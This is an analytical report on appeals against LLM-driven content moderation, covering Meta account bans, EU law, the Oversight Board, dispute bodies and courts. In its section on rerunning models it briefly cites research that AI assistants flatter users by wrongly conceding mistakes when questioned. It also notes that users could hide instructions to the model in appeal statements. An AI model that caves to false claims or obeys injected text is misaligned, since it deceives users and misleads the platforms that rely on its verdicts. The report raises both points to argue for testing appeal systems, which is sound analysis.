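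Such records contain private messages, abuse and lawful speech that users may want to delete, so the platform should restrict access to them and delete them on a set date after the deadline for appeals. Even a complete log can't show whether models trained with different random seeds would have disagreed, because it covers only the model the platform used.

### What a platform could publish

Gomez and colleagues cite a proposal by Marx and colleagues that developers report disagreement between equally good models as routinely as they report test errors. For an LLM moderator, the most informative figure is probably the share of removed posts that would have stayed up on a second run. An invented disclosure might read:

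> In March we reran our model on 20,000 posts it had removed. It would have left up 1,100 of them, or 5.5%. The rate was 4% in English and 11% in Greek. Human reviewers checked all 1,100 and restored 640.

The platform could also report how many test decisions changed in each direction at the last update, how often votes were close, and how many posts it sent to human reviewers. If it trains its own classifiers, it could report the number of copies and the average disagreement between pairs of them. These figures would help abusers little, but publishing each post's score would let them adjust their wording until it passed. The platform should also publish error rates from a separate human check, because a model that always makes the same mistake would score perfectly on consistency.

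### The Oversight Board's inquiry

Platforms do not yet have a common standard for which of these figures to report. The Oversight Board may propose one. Its call for evidence of 1 October 2026 covered auditing, human review and appeals, as well as ways to test LLM moderation, openness with users about enforcement, and research on smaller languages and on images, video and audio. The resulting report, which the Board had not published by early December, will offer guidance to all companies that use LLMs for moderation, not only Meta.

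In one response, CyberWell (2026), a group that monitors antisemitism online, raised the need to interpret posts in context and complained of inconsistent enforcement against accounts with a large reach that repeatedly spread hateful content. Rerunning a model on the same text would not detect that problem if the platform treats large accounts more leniently. An auditor would have to compare the platform's final actions on similar posts from large and small accounts, which requires records of those actions as well as the model's verdicts.

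## What makes an appeal against an automated decision effective?

The user in the example knows that she quoted a stranger's slur to condemn it, and an appeal is her chance to tell the platform. For the appeal to be effective, she needs:

- notice that she can appeal, in a form she can open even if she has lost her account;
- enough time to find out what happened and prepare a reply;
- continued access to the post, the rule and the platform's reasons;
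- a chance to explain herself and supply evidence;
- a new decision-maker with the power to restore the post and cancel the strike;
- an answer that deals with her argument.

One missing part can make the rest of an appeal process useless. For example, a text box doesn't help a user who was never told which post she has to defend.

Users who lose an account often lose the evidence with it. A comment submitted to the Oversight Board in January 2026 called for a record of violations kept off the platform, so that banned users could cite case numbers and show pictures when they ask for help. In its June decision on the Instagram ban, the Board said users should keep access to the company's justification and any exceptions in the policy, and should be able to give written reasons. It also suggested exploring tags such as "it's satire" that link an appeal to an exception.

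The idea of linking appeals to exceptions goes back to a 2021 case about a meme. The meme, posted on Facebook, showed a character with a Turkish flag for a face having to choose between two statements, one denying the Armenian genocide and the other saying the victims deserved it. Meta removed it as hate speech, but most of the Oversight Board thought it condemned hatred. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), the company then let users add context to their appeals, on Facebook from August 2023 and on Instagram from that November. The Board later reported that about eight in ten people who appealed in February 2024 used the option, and that about one in five of those said they had wanted to raise awareness.

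### The account bans of 2026

In March 2026 Meta accused Camille Hanson of fraud and deception and told her it would delete the Facebook and Instagram accounts of the English-teaching business she and her husband run from Portugal. The accounts had nearly a million followers. She appealed. A week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review, according to Constantin, who cites a New York Times investigation. According to Notebookcheck, Meta never said which post was the problem, so she had no specific accusation to answer.

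Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. In a case like hers, the reviewer has to find out who was using the account. Reviewing the posts again may not help, because the hackers may really have posted something forbidden.

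Winning an appeal doesn't always prevent another ban. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned him again days later for copyright violations, then reinstated him a second time. In a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, another user said that Meta had suspended and reinstated his account several times before disabling it permanently. If a platform restores an account without correcting what caused the ban, its software may flag the account again.

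Delay can also make a successful appeal worth very little. On 17 October, Meta disabled the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, on the day of its nationwide demonstrations. The account was offline for hours, and its administrators waited even longer to regain access. Meta apologised and said its AI had mistaken unusually heavy activity for a bot (Ballweber, 2026, *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte*). *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes restrictions that autumn on the campaign of Brazil's President Lula and on a Florida Senate candidate, which Meta also blamed on errors in its systems.

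More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quotes Oversight Board member Michael McConnell, who wrote that banned users often can't appeal, or they find the appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable". The petition is good evidence that many people want human review, but it doesn't show how many of the bans were wrong.

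In its defence, Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff. Its spokesman also pointed out that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. These cases are therefore not a fair basis for judging the new models, but that doesn't excuse the failed appeals, which should have caught the mistakes whichever tool made them.

It is also unclear whether people or AI decide these appeals. Meta said in March that people would continue to play a key role in critical decisions such as appeals against account bans, and Notebookcheck reports that, according to Meta, humans handle these decisions. But Constantin writes that Meta also said in March that it would give AI more power over the appeals. Meta could resolve this for each user by saying in its reply whether a person had reviewed the case.

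### What EU law requires

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, when a platform removes or demotes a post, suspends or closes an account, or cuts off payments. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The complaint system must be easy to use and help people submit precise, well-supported complaints. The platform must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, reverse its decision if a complaint gives sufficient grounds, and explain the outcome and mention outside options for redress in its reply. Micro and small companies are generally exempt.

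Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of ...". A model may sort complaints, summarise them or recommend a result, but it may not decide them alone.

The wording leaves some room for argument about how much the staff must do. Suppose a supervisor watches a dashboard while a model rejects 10,000 complaints. The platform could call this supervision, but nobody took part in any individual decision, so each one seems to rest on automated means alone. Compliance is less clear if an employee opens every case and approves the model's recommendation within five seconds.

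Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to the first decision as well as the appeal. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

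Removing one post will often be too minor to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but losing an account that someone needs for work may be serious enough. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to X, whose software had restricted the visibility of an account that Danny Mekić used professionally.

A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who merely approves what the software decides. EU data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a classifier's score if reviewers nearly always follow it.

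For most moderation disputes, Article 20 is easier to use than Article 22, because it covers even a single demoted post and doesn't require a serious effect. Article 22 protects only individuals, so an organisation such as No Kings could not rely on it, but it can apply to services that are too small for Article 20. Hanson's business operates from Portugal, so both articles could be relevant to her case. Whether Meta complied with them would depend largely on whether a person or an automated system rejected her appeal.

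### The Commission's case against Meta

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to European Interest, users could not submit explanations or supporting evidence with their appeals. The owner of a Facebook page, for instance, could not attach a document to prove ownership. Meta denied breaking the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

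The finding is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that it has let users add context since 2023. One possible explanation is that users could choose a reason from a list but not write their own. That would fit a complaint on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that users could only press an "appeal" button and could not write a response.

Meta then offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026 (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The company has four months to add a text box where users can explain their complaint and to let them attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). A user in the EU could then explain that she had quoted a slur to condemn it, or attach proof that someone had hacked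 her account.

These changes let users submit more evidence, but critics question how Meta will review it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship and recorded more than 700 reports across Europe this year. Dimitratou asked Meta to explain who checks the evidence and how much of that work is automated. She also wants the Commission to push for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The Commission said that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant, and that it could open new proceedings. It currently has none open on Meta's moderation or appeals.

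### Running the same model again

The Oversight Board said in its June principles that an appeal against an account ban is not effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process and expects "different results with the same inputs".

A non-deterministic model can in fact give different results with the same inputs, and this makes matters worse, because the appeal then appears to work. Suppose an LLM moderator finds a post violating in 70% of independent runs, and the platform has removed it. A second run will restore it 30% of the time. If the user can appeal three times, the chance that at least one run restores it is:

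1 − 0.7³ = 1 − 0.343 = 0.657, or about 66%

The user's explanation cannot affect the outcome of her appeal, because the model never receives it.

| How often the model finds the post violating | Restored after one appeal | Restored within three appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of runs | 45% | 83% |
| 70% of runs | 30% | 66% |
| 95% of runs | 5% | 14% |
| Every run (a deterministic model) | 0% | 0% |

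Neither kind of model evaluates the grounds for an appeal. A deterministic model is at least consistent, because it rejects every appeal. With a non-deterministic model, a user who posted a real insult and a user who condemned one have the same chance of success if both posts score 70%. Users who appeal repeatedly are also more likely to succeed than those who accept the first refusal.

Rerunning the model also works against users whose posts survive. Under the DSA, someone who reported a post can complain that the platform left it up. If that complaint triggers another run, the model will remove the post 70% of the time, so the outcome may depend on who complains last.

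It would be fairer for a platform to allow a further appeal whenever a user has something new to show than to limit everyone to one appeal. A one-appeal limit would shut out people who find new evidence later.

Adding the user's statement to the prompt changes the inputs, but the platform should still test whether the model responds to the argument, by running the same removed posts many times with different statements. If the model restored condemnations of slurs in 30% of runs with no statement, 32% with an irrelevant one and 85% with an explanation that the user was quoting the slur, that would be good evidence that the explanation matters. The platform should then attach the same explanation to real insults. If the model restores 85% of those too, it is accepting the explanation even when it is false.

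In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found this weakness in AI assistants, which often wrongly admitted to mistakes when a user merely questioned a correct answer. Newer models may do this less. A user could also hide instructions to the model in her statement, so the platform needs to test for that as well.

### Does the reviewer have to be human?

A human reviewer can repeat the model's mistake, much as a second run of the model might. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when they have evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, they gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of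 the time and the most experienced about 46%. Moderators do different work, but a reviewer who opens a case marked "hate speech, 97% confidence" also sees the system's answer before deciding.

A case the BBC investigated in 2025 shows how human review can fail. A man spent a month appealing against an Instagram ban. The BBC understood that a human moderator had double-checked his case and upheld the ban, according to the report quoted by Slashdot. Instagram later restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong, but it banned him again a few hours after the BBC asked Meta about him.

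Reviewers also need time. Meta received more than 7.3 million appeals in the first 28 days of February 2024, or about 260,000 a day. That volume puts pressure on a company to spend only seconds on each appeal. Harrison Dupré reported that in November 2026 Meta employees described "skeleton teams" and said it had become harder for users to get a bad decision fixed.

Better interface design can reduce automation bias. In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. People using these interfaces followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation, though they liked the most effective designs least. A platform could similarly show the reviewer the post, the rule and the user's statement, and reveal the model's verdict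 only after the reviewer has decided.

Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes concerns enforcement on average, while appeals concentrate on disputed cases, so it doesn't show that human review is pointless. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, and 300 of them had their posts wrongly removed. The model that removed the posts changes its decision in 5% of reruns, so rerunning it would restore 15 of the wrongly removed posts and 35 of the rightly removed ones, leaving 320 wrong outcomes. A human reviewer who gets one case in ten wrong would restore 270 of the wrongly removed posts and 70 of the rightly removed ones, leaving 100 wrong outcomes.

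This example makes the generous assumption that whatever misled the model doesn't mislead the human reviewer. If she missed half of the wrongly removed posts, 220 outcomes would be wrong, which is still fewer than with the rerun. A reviewer can therefore make more mistakes than the model on ordinary posts and still be a better judge of appeals against its decisions, as long as the two make different mistakes.

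A second model could offer the same advantage, and it can read long threads in many languages without fatigue. But models from different developers share some errors, and extra context can cause more, as it did when Claude Haiku labelled replies in Yue's study. Before calling the second model an independent review, the platform would have to show that it corrects the first's mistakes, including in smaller languages.

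An appeal's effectiveness also depends on what the reviewer is allowed to conclude. A user may argue that the rule is unclear, or that the people who wrote it didn't consider her situation. An LLM that must apply the written policy can't properly accept either argument, although it could refer the case to staff who can change the policy. An automated reviewer can notice that the post about the bus quotes a slur, but the appeal must be able to reach someone with authority over the rule.

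The Oversight Board asks companies to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially for accounts closed after one violation. This is weaker than the DSA's rule, which doesn't allow a fully automated decision on any complaint. It also depends on the platform identifying edge cases, and a model that is consistently wrong won't flag them. For account bans, where a mistake can cost someone their income, sending every appeal to a person would be safer. For a warning label on one post, a well-tested second model might be enough where the law permits it, with a person available if the user still objects.

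### What reversal rates measure

By early 2026, according to the European Commission, people had used platforms' internal complaint systems to challenge about 165 million moderation decisions in the EU, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. The reversal rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers read the complaints carefully, because a platform could get the same rate by rerunning a non-deterministic model on posts that the model flags 70% of the time.

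The reversal rate on appeal does not measure a platform's error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 10%. Users appeal 300 of the wrongful removals and 100 of the correct ones. Reviewers reverse 240 of the wrongful removals and 10 of the correct ones. The reversal rate is 250 out of 400, or 62.5%, yet 760 wrongly removed posts remain offline.

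If the platform rejected every appeal instead, its reversal rate would fall to zero, but its error rate would still be 10%. A low reversal rate can therefore mean that the first decisions were good or that the appeals were useless. A high rate may mean that the platform made many mistakes, or that its appeal form is so long that only people with strong cases finish it. In the case of the Colombian police cartoon, 98% of appeals succeeded, which is strong evidence about that image but almost none about Meta's other removals.

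To estimate its error rate, a platform has to check a random sample of all its removals, including those nobody appealed. In January 2025, Meta roughly estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. Checking a sample of rejected appeals would also show how often the appeal system misses a mistake. Outside bodies provide some evidence of this. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reported that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, had found more than 1,700 platform decisions to be wrong by May 2026.

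### Do appeals make people feel fairly treated?

The petition's complaints are much the same as those recorded in early research. According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), a study by Sarah Myers West found that social media users lacked clear instructions on how to appeal, received no reply and could not reach a person.

Offering an appeal may not be enough to change how people see an automated decision. In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios ran a large online experiment that tested several designs for appealing against automated moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made participants see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants contested the decision, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. Many asked for a human review.

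This result is easy to overstate because, as *AppealMod* (2023) points out, the scenarios were hypothetical and the written appeals could not change the unfavourable outcome. The experiment therefore shows how people react to losing an appeal they could not have won. Some participants might have felt differently if they had won or received a reply that answered their argument.

Later studies suggest what people want from a review. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, and they considered human review with participation the fairest. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) found that a text box for comments gave people who report posts a greater sense of having a voice.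 This is mildly encouraging for the text box Meta has promised, although the study didn't cover people whose posts are removed.

*AppealMod* reports a four-month field experiment conducted with volunteer moderators in a Reddit community of more than 29 million users. Banned users in one group had to answer extra questions before a moderator saw their appeal, and everyone who finished got an individual human review. Moderators saw only about 30% of that group's initial appeals, but they granted roughly as many as in the group without the questions. The questions seem to have discouraged mostly people whose appeals would have failed, though they may also have deterred some who deserved to win but struggled with the form.

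Users can also feel heard without getting the right result. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) observed that efforts to make moderation work better often have little to do with efforts to change how people see it. If Meta's new text box makes users more satisfied but Meta restores no more of the posts it wrongly removed, the appeal will not have become more effective.

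## Who outside the platform can review a decision, and how is a wrong one put right?

A platform that hears an appeal against its own decision is judging its own case. The Guiding Principles allow this as a first step because a company can often fix a mistake faster than anyone else. But under the official commentary, reprinted in Shift's *Access to remedy*, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. If the two sides can't agree, an independent third party should decide.

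### The remedy pillar

Principle 25 makes states responsible for ensuring that people harmed by companies can get an effective remedy. Under Principle 26, states should lower barriers to using the courts, such as high costs and a lack of lawyers. Principle 27 adds public bodies outside the courts, such as ombudsman offices, because courts can't handle every complaint. Under Principle 28, states should also help people reach private complaint procedures.

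Principle 29 asks companies to run or join a grievance procedure, which must not prevent people from going to court. People can use the procedure to raise any legitimate concern, without having to allege a human rights abuse. Principle 30 asks for similar procedures in industry schemes such as codes of conduct.

Principle 31 lists the criteria for an effective grievance mechanism outside the courts. The last column applies each one to the post condemning a slur on the bus.

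| Criterion | What it requires | What the user would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users trust it, and someone is accountable for its fair conduct | Can the platform influence the reviewer? |
| Accessible | Users know about it and get help with barriers such as language or cost | Did the removal notice mention it? |
| Predictable | It has a known procedure, a rough timetable, clear possible outcomes and a way to monitor whether they happen | When will she get an answer, and who checks that the post returns? |
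| Equitable | Users have reasonable access to information, advice and expertise | Can she see what the platform told the reviewer? |
| Transparent | Users hear how their case is going, and the public can judge the mechanism's performance | How often do users like her win? |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes and remedies accord with human rights | Does the reviewer consider free expression, or only the platform's rules? |
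| A source of continuous learning | Those who run it use complaints to prevent future harm | Will the next person who quotes a slur keep her post? |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Those who run it consult users on its design and try to settle complaints through dialogue | Did anyone ask users how it should work? |

The eighth criterion applies only to mechanisms that companies help to run. Courts fall under Principle 26, whose commentary emphasises their impartiality, integrity and ability to provide due process.

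### The Oversight Board

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which also gave the grant that set up a separate dispute body in the EU, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust prevents Meta from cutting a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling. It gives less protection against longer-term financial pressure, since the Board will eventually need more money and Meta has been its source.

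The Board decides very few of the appeals it receives. In 2023 users sent it nearly 400,000 appeals and it issued just over 50 decisions, or about one for every 7,500. It chooses cases that could affect many users or that raise important questions about Meta's policies. The user in the bus example would therefore have almost no chance of a hearing, unless the Board wanted to use her post to examine how Meta treats quoted slurs in general.

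Meta has promised to carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, and to apply them to identical posts in the same context where feasible. It also commits to considering the Board's policy recommendations publicly, but does not have to adopt them (Tech Brew, 2026). A user can therefore win her case without Meta changing the rule or software that caused the mistake.

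Until this year, users could bring the Board disputes about posts but not about losing an account. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reported the plan for a pilot on accounts, which led to the June decision upholding an Instagram ban. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes another account case, which the Board announced on 2 December.

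In February 2026 Meta disabled an Instagram account that, according to Meta, had posted nothing except its profile picture. The picture showed Horia Sima, a leader of Romania's fascist Iron Guard, and the wartime dictator Ion Antonescu saluting in front of a banner of the Guard's founder. The account's name contained a racial slur and a reference to Jewish people. After two users reported the account, a human reviewer found the picture broke Meta's rules. Meta removed the picture, applied a severe strike and disabled the account.

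If someone had posted the same photograph, Meta would have removed it, but Meta treated the profile picture as evidence of the whole account's purpose. Meta told the Board that it can be hard to judge a user's intent from account-level information, and that it sometimes closes an account because of a single element of the profile. The same difficulty could affect people who put a slur in their account name because their own community has reclaimed it. Meta may disable an account over such a name if the broader context shows an intent to break the rules, so the result depends on how well a reviewer or a model assesses that context.

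Meta referred both this case and the one decided in June to the Board, and neither account holder had appealed. The pilot has therefore begun with questions Meta wanted answered. An appeal from a banned user with a strong case against Meta would be a better test of the Board's independence.

Users may trust a panel like this more than the alternatives. In a 2022 experiment, Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than either juries or algorithms. Earlier research had suggested that juries would seem the most legitimate, because jurors are independent and represent other users.

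But agreement with the decision affected the ratings more than the process did. A banned user is therefore unlikely to accept a ruling against him just because experts made it. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether expert panels make better decisions.

Judged by Principle 31, the Oversight Board does best at publishing its reasoning and applying human rights standards, and worst at providing access. It helps ordinary users mainly through rulings in other people's cases, which might change how Meta treats their own.

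### Dispute bodies under the DSA

Users in the EU can also turn to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21 of the DSA. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that a user may choose any certified body that covers her type of dispute, including one in another country. National regulators certify these bodies for up to five years. A body must be independent of both platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and not tie its members' pay to the outcome.

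Platforms must engage in good faith with the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies but don't have to follow their decisions, so a user can win and still not get her post back. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, trace the lack of binding force to fears that binding decisions would privatise the judicial system. Those fears are consistent with Article 14 of the ICCPR, since a private body with the power to bind people would need many of a court's safeguards.

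Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of eleven certified bodies. It received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report.

That increase may reflect a change in the mix of cases rather than more mistakes by platforms. The new figures include more than 1,000 cases in which platforms had left up suspected scams, and the Centre found a violation in 86% of them, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*. The previous report covered only 45 such cases. As with internal appeals, neither percentage measures how often platforms are wrong overall.

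Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), published in May, gives a fuller breakdown for April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre made more than 10,200 decisions:

| What happened | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The platform did not provide the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| The Centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| The Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

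Users therefore won 88% of the decisions, but in most of their wins nobody at the Centre had seen the content. The most relevant figure for someone like the user in the bus example is 45%, the share of hate speech removals that the Centre overturned after reviewing the posts (35 of 77). It overturned 70% of decisions to leave reported hate speech online.

The system works worst for people who have lost an account. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions but could review fewer than 150 (under 3%). It agreed with the platform in about two thirds of those it reviewed. If the unreviewed cases were similar, most default wins over accounts would have gone to people the platform had banned correctly. They may not be, because platforms might find it easier to supply content in their strongest cases. Either way, a default win is not evidence that the ban was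 wrong, so the platform has an excuse to ignore it.

When the Centre reviews a suspension, it asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. This makes sense when one serious post caused the suspension. But suppose a platform suspends an account after five strikes, and the second was a mistake. The last post could be a clear violation, and the user would still have only four valid strikes. The reviewer needs the account's whole history to catch the mistake.

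At the time of the May report, the Centre did not accept disputes about hacked accounts. Hungary's dispute body also rejected disputes about suspensions that followed hacking, because it could not identify a separate decision to challenge under Article 21. If hackers used an EU user's account to post forbidden material, the user might therefore have to go to court.

Some platforms cooperate much more than others. In the year to September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. In 2025, YouTube, which Google owns, argued that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive user data (*YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*). YouTube and the Centre later agreed on terms for sharing data, so privacy alone no longer convincingly explains why Google shared so little.

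The best figures on compliance come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives two measures from User Rights' 2025 data. The platform ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform's original decision. The person who complained got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms.

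Some of the authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in seeing the system grow. That interest doesn't explain the gap between TikTok and Meta. The Appeals Centre had a similar experience. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. HateAid (2025), a group that supports people facing online abuse, tested the whole process by reporting illegal content, complaining to the platforms and in many cases going to a dispute body. The platforms removed only about half of what it reported.

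Sullivan and colleagues think the main flaw is the fee structure. All eleven bodies are free for users, and the platform pays even when it wins. The idea for Article 21 drew on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside review made moderation more accurate. But in the experiment the decisions were binding, and users paid a fee, which they got back only if they won. The final law lets bodies charge users a nominal fee, but a body that does so will lose users to one that doesn't. Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026, when new rules cut this to zero.

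The three people making this argument work with a group of online platforms, which would save money if fewer people complained. They still have a point about incentives, because a body that earns a fee for each case has a reason to attract many cases and spend little time on each. Charging complainants a fee would discourage careless complaints, but it would also discourage people with little money and would not make Meta comply. Regulators could start by requiring platforms to hand over the content and report whether they followed each decision.

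### Courts

A court can issue an order that the platform must obey. Whether a user can get one depends mostly on the country.

In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on two cases in which Facebook had deleted posts about migrants as hate speech and temporarily restricted the users' accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could set standards stricter than the criminal law and reserve the right to remove posts and suspend accounts. But it held that Facebook's terms had to balance users' freedom of expression fairly against the company's freedom to run its business.

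The terms were invalid because they did not guarantee a fair procedure. They had to commit Facebook to telling users when it removed a post, at least afterwards, and generally to telling them before it suspended an account. In both cases, Facebook also had to give its reasons, let the user respond, and then make a new decision. Without valid terms, Facebook had no contractual right to delete the posts, and the court ordered it to restore them.

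The users won because a procedure was missing, so Facebook could not justify the removals by showing that the posts broke its hate speech rule. The court relied on contract law and the German constitution, and did not need to treat Facebook as a tribunal under Article 14. The ruling is probably the clearest example of a national court giving users due process against a platform. Its reasoning also applies to automated removals, since a user's contract is the same whether a person or a model deletes the post.

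American law gives users much less recourse. The First Amendment restricts the government, and US courts have refused to treat large platforms as part of the government. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from most claims over what they publish or remove.

In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate content and required them to explain removals to users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it chooses what to include in a feed under its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

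The ruling left more room for laws that require platforms to explain their decisions. Lower courts must ask whether the explanations such a law requires unduly burden the platform's speech. A law that required only a short notice might survive that test even if one that demanded a detailed explanation for every deleted comment did not.

In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a large language model to decide what counts as hateful. She was unsure whether a human being has made an expressive choice in that case. If not, the Constitution might protect the removal less. The Court has not decided this, and a platform would answer that its staff wrote the policy and chose the model. That answer becomes less convincing the less well its staff can predict what the model will do with a given post.

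A user has a different claim if officials prompted the removal. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the US Justice Department asked Meta to shut down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents in Chicago, and Meta did so. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But a request is not always coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, the Court ruled that users lacked standing to sue because they had not shown that government pressure had caused the restrictions on their posts and was likely to cause more.

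Brazilian courts have been more willing to intervene. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court made platforms liable for more of what their users post, but it also told them to adopt due process rules. On 15 October 2026, during the presidential election, a court ordered Meta to stop limiting the reach of President Lula's accounts. A presidential candidate can get an urgent order during a campaign, but hiring a lawyer is rarely worthwhile over one deleted post.

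### What puts a wrong decision right

The commentary on Principle 25 lists apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, punishment and the prevention of further harm as possible remedies. For a wrongly removed post, restitution means restoring it, cancelling the strike and undoing whatever followed from the strike. If the strike on the bus post was the fifth and led to a ban, the platform has to restore the account too. If it led to a month without recommendations, lifting the restriction prevents further harm but does not bring back the readers she lost.

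Restoring a post's reach is harder than restoring the post itself. Dispute bodies can take weeks. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average in the period covered by its May report, though it has since cut its turnaround time by two weeks. Few people will see a post about last month's news if it is restored to the bottom of a profile. The platform could recommend the post again as if it were new, which seems reasonable if it is still relevant but pointless if it is an invitation to a past event.

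Money can make up for some of this, particularly for people who earn a living from their accounts. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of the Act. A user would have to prove both the breach and the loss, and a wrong decision reached through a proper procedure may not be a breach. In the United States, Meta paid $25 million to settle Donald Trump's lawsuit over his 2021 suspension from Facebook. A federal judge had dismissed his similar suit against Twitter in 2022, so the payment is poor evidence that other suspended users could win in court.

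None of these remedies helps the next user. In October 2020 a woman in Brazil posted photographs on Instagram to show the symptoms of breast cancer, some with visible nipples. Meta's rules allowed this, but its software removed the post without human review. When the Oversight Board chose the case, Meta restored the post and argued that nothing was left to decide. The Board disagreed. If it had accepted the argument, Meta could have avoided any ruling by reversing its decision once the Board chose a case.

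The Board overturned the removal and recommended better detection of text in images, human review of appeals, and regular checks on a sample of automated removals. Meta improved its software's ability to recognise posts about breast cancer, so the ruling on one post also protected other users. Over 30 days in early 2023, the improved software sent about 2,500 posts to human reviewers that Meta would previously have removed automatically.

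In the Colombian police cartoon case, nobody connected the individual complaints to their common cause. Meta's software removed the post 16 months after the user shared it. Roughly 211 appeals succeeded, but each restored only one post, and the software kept removing others because the cartoon was still in Meta's bank of images to remove. If Meta had automatically reviewed any banked image after ten successful appeals, it could have prevented most of those removals, along with others that users never appealed.

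The Board similarly recommended that Meta re-examine banked images with high rates of successful appeals, set time limits for removing wrongly banked ones, and publish error rates. When an image has been wrongly banked, staff can delete its entry from the bank, find every post it matched, restore those posts and cancel the strikes.

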